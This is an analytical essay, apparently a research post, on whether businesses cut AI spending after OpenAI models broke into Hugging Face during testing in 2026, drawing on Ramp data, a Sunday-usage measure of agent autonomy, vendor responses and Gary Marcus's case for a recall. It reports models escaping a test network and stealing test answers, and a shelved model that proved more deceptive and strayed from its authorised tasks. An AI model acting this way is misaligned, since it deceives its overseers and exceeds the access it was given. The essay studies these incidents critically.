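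OpenAI's share was flat before the break-in and rose by 1.1 points between June and October. Its best month was September, when reporters revealed the Australian breach, attempts to hack American government sites, and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. One point is about 850 businesses in this sample, so the data would clearly have shown a wave of cancellations, which KPMG's survey of about 200 companies could have missed.

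The figures mainly measure whether companies reacted quickly. The July share includes only ten days after OpenAI's admission, and a company with an annual contract may have to wait until renewal to leave. A company that signed in March 2026 and lost faith in OpenAI that summer might still be paying in February 2027.

There is also no control group of similar companies that never heard the news. If OpenAI's new models would otherwise have raised its share by one point a month, its share would have reached 43.5% in October instead of 40.6%. In that case, OpenAI would have lost about one in fifteen of the customers it would otherwise have had because of the break-ins, even though its share still rose.

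Anthropic is a poor control group because it soon disclosed break-ins of its own. But if buyers had put most of the blame on OpenAI, Anthropic should have gained on it faster in July and August. Its growth slowed instead, from 1.4 points in June to an average of 0.6 a month over the next four months. In *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, Kitson (2026) reports an explanation from Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, that developers liked OpenAI's latest products, while Anthropic's most powerful model, Fable, was expensive and had strict data-storage requirements. Anthropic had told users it would keep their data for 30 days, and they complained. Customers may care more about how a seller handles their data than about what its models did to Hugging Face.

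Customers could easily have changed suppliers. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools as minimal, and the businesses that spend most on AI already use several suppliers. Finding a supplier with a clean record was harder. In October, SpaceXAI, which was not among the four companies in the timeline, gained 2.2 percentage points to reach 6.3%. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, attributes the gain to its coding product, a popular agent and its computing power, so these customers do not seem to have been looking for a less autonomous product.

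Businesses did not rush to open-source models either. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 5.8% of businesses with AI spending used platforms that offer such models in June, up from 4.5% in January. The share rose to 6.4% by August, about the same pace of growth as before. Nearly all of these businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

The closest thing to a sign of weaker demand is an apparent pause in the share of businesses that pay for any AI product, though revisions to the July figure probably explain most of it. The share was nearly 56% in July, according to Kitson, and 55.9% in September, according to Benaich, before rising to 56.8% in October. Two flat months after the break-ins could mean that some newcomers hesitated, but Kharazian puts September's growth at 0.66 points, and Ramp described adoption as still growing in August.

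All this evidence comes from Ramp's customers, many of them technology companies. A hospital or a builder may be more easily frightened than a software company. Kitson notes that the index misses large corporations that use other expense systems. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, adds that it misses free tools and AI features inside other software. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* shows card spending at a new high in July, but Slash also sells cards to businesses, and its data end nine days after OpenAI's admission.

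### How much they spent

A company that cut its AI budget from $100,000 a month to $20 would still count as an adopter. This matters because spending is concentrated, with Kharazian reporting that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data. That revenue would fall by 8% if the top 1% cut their spending by a tenth, but by only 2% if a tenth of the other customers left, assuming they were typical spenders.

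Median spending among the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, just after the break-ins, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp suggests that spending fell because engineers were on holiday and AI had become cheaper. The price of a million tokens, the fragments of text by which sellers measure use, had fallen by 41% since March. Some companies had also made cheaper models the default for their staff.

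Businesses told Ramp that they moved to cheaper models to save money and that these models did the job well. From the outside, the move could look like caution, because cheaper models are usually less capable. By October, the top 1% were spending about $10,200 per employee, so the August fall did not last, whatever caused it.

In October, businesses' use of AI grew much faster than their spending on it. Spending on tokens rose by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, while the average price fell by 21%. If these figures cover the same purchases, businesses had the models process about 28% more text than in September. They were not limiting their use of AI, though they may have been monitoring it more closely.

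Sales of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved in the break-in, are a more specific test. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Sol made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI in the month it covered, and that in July they spent more on Sol than on Anthropic's Fable 5, which cost twice as much per token. Most of July came before OpenAI said Sol was involved, so this shows only that Sol was popular when the news broke. In October, the two companies' most powerful models, including Sol, accounted for 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7% a month earlier.

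Customer-support departments' share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. If total assigned spending had stayed the same, theirs would have risen about seventeenfold. Kharazian thinks these departments may be using the models for customer-service chatbots. If so, neither the break-ins nor the older stories about Air Canada and Cursor stopped companies from letting AI talk to customers.

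The department figures are new, though, and a few very large customers could explain much of the rise. Support bots can also do less damage than coding agents, so a cautious company might start with them. Engineering teams, which use the agents with the widest access, still accounted for 72% of the assigned spending in October, down from a higher share in the summer.

### Sundays and autonomy

A company that kept paying but restricted its agents would not show up in these totals. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian and Stevens (2026) tried to measure autonomy by looking at when businesses use AI. Agents that work around the clock should use as many tokens on Sunday as on Tuesday. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its 6.5% share of card payments. Kharazian and Stevens conclude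 that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

How much the fall says about autonomy depends on how people work. Suppose that a share *a* of tokens comes from agents that run equally on all seven days, and that a share *h* of everything else falls on a Sunday. Sunday's share of the total is then

$$S = \frac{a}{7} + (1-a)\,h$$

Ramp observes *S* but neither *a* nor *h*. Different assumptions about *h* give very different answers:

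| Share of human-led use that falls on Sunday | Round-the-clock agents, late 2025 | Round-the-clock agents, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5%, as with card payments | 42% | About 0% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |
| Falls from 8.7% to 4.3% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, autonomy does not change. This could happen if the early customers were start-ups whose staff worked weekends and the later ones were ordinary companies whose staff did not. Card payments are also a doubtful guide to when people work, because they include weekend travel and automatic renewals.

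Holidays explain little of the fall. The last quarter includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, when quiet weekdays increase Sunday's share. But losing two working days in each of three weeks would raise the quarter's average by less than half a point, and the actual difference was 3.5 points.

A bigger problem is that agents can also work unsupervised during the week. A developer might give Replit's agent a task on Tuesday morning and come back 200 minutes later. All the tokens would fall within office hours, although nobody had watched the agent work. The Sunday test is good evidence against software factories that run nonstop, but it can't distinguish this developer from one who approves every command.

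Other evidence suggests that people delegate more as they get used to agents. The Anthropic analysis that Mittal and colleagues cite found that users handed over a whole task in a rising share of Claude Code interactions, but the analysis ended in August 2025, long before the break-ins. Both trends could be real, because people may start most of the work themselves and then leave the agent alone for longer. The sellers could settle the question by publishing monthly figures on how often customers turn off approval prompts.

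Even if autonomy did fall, the break-ins may not be the reason. Kharazian and Stevens say that the weekend share fell over a year, and the news broke in July. Comparing the weeks just before and after 21 July would be more useful than comparing two quarters.

### What the sellers changed

OpenAI reacted much more strongly than its customers did. In July, it took the prototype out of use and tightened controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". On 18 August, it said it had paused model testing for two weeks and that some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Later that month, it admitted that it could have responded sooner to early signs of trouble. Kobie reports that OpenAI also planned to isolate its test environments better and restrict their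 internet access.

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, Mills reports. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, attribute to security. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

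OpenAI's share of businesses was rising, so buyers did not force these changes by leaving. They may still have influenced OpenAI, which could have made the changes to avoid losing customers over a model that strayed from its authorised tasks. A spokesperson told Mills, "People want to know AI is being developed safely." "People" could mean customers, voters or both.

Regulators had done little by August. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the Hugging Face attack as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft predates the disclosure of the attack, and developers would have to report only certain serious events outside structured testing. The attack happened during a test, so the bill would probably not have required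 OpenAI to report it.

Rike and Buchanan report that by early October the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over unfair business practices, and that leading AI companies had signed a voluntary safety agreement with the Trump administration. OpenAI had slowed down before either happened, though it may have hoped to prevent something stricter.

OpenAI would also have wanted to prevent a repeat even if the incident had stayed private. A test is useless if the models steal the answers, and these models had moved through OpenAI's own research network on their way out. Publicity probably made the company's response faster and more open. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned. These were mostly OpenAI's peers, and their opinion may matter because the company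 needs to hire from the same small field.

Most of the changes affect how OpenAI trains and tests models, and few restrict what customers' agents may do. The same week they covered the cancelled release, Rike and Buchanan reported that OpenAI had announced a new personal agent, Dots, at its developer event. They also reported that over 100 companies had signed up to an open-source safety platform for agents from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Sellers evidently expected customers to want more agents and better ways to control them.

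OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held talks on a body to set safety standards, according to Rike and Buchanan's issue of 18 September, and OpenAI outlined a plan for disclosing future incidents. Common standards make sense if buyers blame all AI companies for one company's failure, because each company then has a stake in how careful the others are. But a member can still gain by breaking the rules if nobody enforces them.

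### The case for a recall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks none of this is enough. In October, after reports of another serious incident at Anthropic, he called on the government to take open-ended agents with internet access off the market until their makers could fix them, as it would a car with defective brakes. He compared the administration's request for more disclosure to asking criminals for monthly reports on their crimes.

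In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) argues that what matters is whether people can control the models and whether the models are free to roam the internet, not how intelligent they are. He had already asked "How about the others?" in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, anticipating the objection that most of the incidents did no known harm.

The best argument against a recall is that most of the known break-ins happened while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were running tests, and taking agents away from customers would not have stopped those tests. At Hugging Face, the filters that protect the commercial product were off. Mills reports that security researchers see simple fixes for some of what went wrong there, and that some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off. A recall would also take useful agents away from companies that supervise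 them properly.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product. The filters may stop it from hacking, but they do not remove its tendency to work around obstacles, which can do damage in many other ways. Other AI executives and researchers told Mills they doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour, since the models find methods no human has thought of. A car recall is usually based on some idea of how often the brakes fail. Nobody outside the companies has a comparable figure for agents, so it is hard to say whether a recall is justified.

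Marcus has also proposed less drastic measures. He told PBS that AI needs industry standards that can change over time, as in finance, where firms must follow best practice. He has long wanted independent scientists to review AI models as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. A review that began only when a company wanted to sell a model would not have covered the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, but the FDA's rules for new drugs apply earlier, before a company first tests a drug on people.
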